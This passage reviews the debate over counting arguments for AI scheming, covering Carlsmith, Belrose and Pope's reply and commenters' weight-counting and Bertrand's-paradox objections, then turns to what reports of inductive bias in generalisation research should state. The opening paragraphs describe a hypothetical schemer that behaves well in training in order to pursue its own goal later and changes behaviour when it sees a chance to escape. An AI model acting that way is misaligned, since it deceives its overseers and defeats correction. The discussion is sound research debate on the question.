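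Carlsmith examines an argument based on counting goals. A model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well in training, because that would let it pursue the goal afterwards. A model that isn't scheming gets high reward only if its goals are fairly specific. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming only mean that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

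In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on new sums, yet networks do learn to add. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one. They put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

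Their parody counts functions, and commenters under the essay object that it should count settings of the weights, or programs, instead. Suppose a network's weights amount to 20 bits. A rule that takes 5 bits to specify leaves 15 bits free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings implement it, while a rule that takes 12 bits has only 2⁸ = 256 settings. Simple rules are common when counted this way, so it no longer follows that the network will fail to generalise. Another commenter asks what counting still adds once simplicity determines the weights. The number of goals of each kind still matters. If there is one honest goal of 5 bits and 1,000 scheming goals of 12 bits, the scheming goals together have about 8 times as many settings. With only 10 scheming goals, the honest goal has about 13 times as many. These figures are invented, and nobody has the real ones.

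*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen uniformly inside the circle. The post concludes that such counts depend on a sampling process, and that they should carry less weight the less that process resembles actual training. A commenter replies that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of possibilities. The post's author answers that this is itself a counting argument about counting arguments.

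Belrose and Pope also offer evidence that real networks prefer functions that vary slowly. They argue that training should therefore disfavour schemers, which have to change their behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that they could escape. As in Goodman's puzzle, whether a schemer changes depends on how we describe it, because its behaviour switches when it gets the chance but it pursues the same goal throughout. The preference for slowly varying functions counts against scheming only if the description of its behaviour is closer to what training makes easy, and experiments on small networks don't establish that. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity in this debate are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how training selects for it, and this complaint could be made against both sides.

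### What a report of a bias should state

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers on how language-processing systems generalise. They found little agreement about what good generalisation is or how the results of different studies relate. They propose that researchers classify each experiment on five axes and publish the classification as an "evaluation card".

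| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| Why the researchers ran the test | Practical use, comparison with people, whether the model learned the intended task, fairness |
| What kind of generalisation it concerns | Combining known parts, grammatical structure, new tasks, new languages, new domains, robustness |
| What changes between training and test data | The inputs, the labels, both, or an assumed change |
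| Where the change comes from | Natural differences, a deliberate split of natural data, generated data on one side, entirely generated data |
| At which stages the data differ | Training and test, fine-tuning and test, pretraining and training, pretraining and test |

Hupkes and colleagues stress the purpose of a test because it affects what a failure means. When researchers test whether a model learned the intended task, they treat a failure to generalise as proof that it didn't. That inference is risky if the training set is ambiguous, because the data give the model no information about which rule the researchers intended. When they compare the model with people, the same failure shows only that the two extend the data differently.

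The card is useful but too coarse for disputes about bias. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's test of nesting and Wilson and Frank's replication would probably get the same marks on all five axes, even though they reached opposite conclusions about transformers. A report of a bias therefore needs further details:

- the whole learner, including its depth, starting weights, optimiser, objective, number of training steps and any pretraining
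- every candidate rule, with the answer it gives to each kind of test item, so that readers can see which rules the items fail to separate and can add rules of their own
- the number of random seeds and the result of each run, as well as any summary score
- how often the model's answers matched none of the candidates
- whether the test put two cues in conflict or suppressed one of them

With these details, the claim "transformers have a counting bias" might read like this for Wilson and Frank's first experiment: "We trained transformers with a one-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder from 100 random seeds, with heavy dropout, for 3,000 passes over four nine-symbol strings. We tested them on strings of three to seven symbols with the odd symbol in every position. Of the 100 runs, 79 followed the counting rule on every item, and none followed the hierarchical or linear rule on every item."
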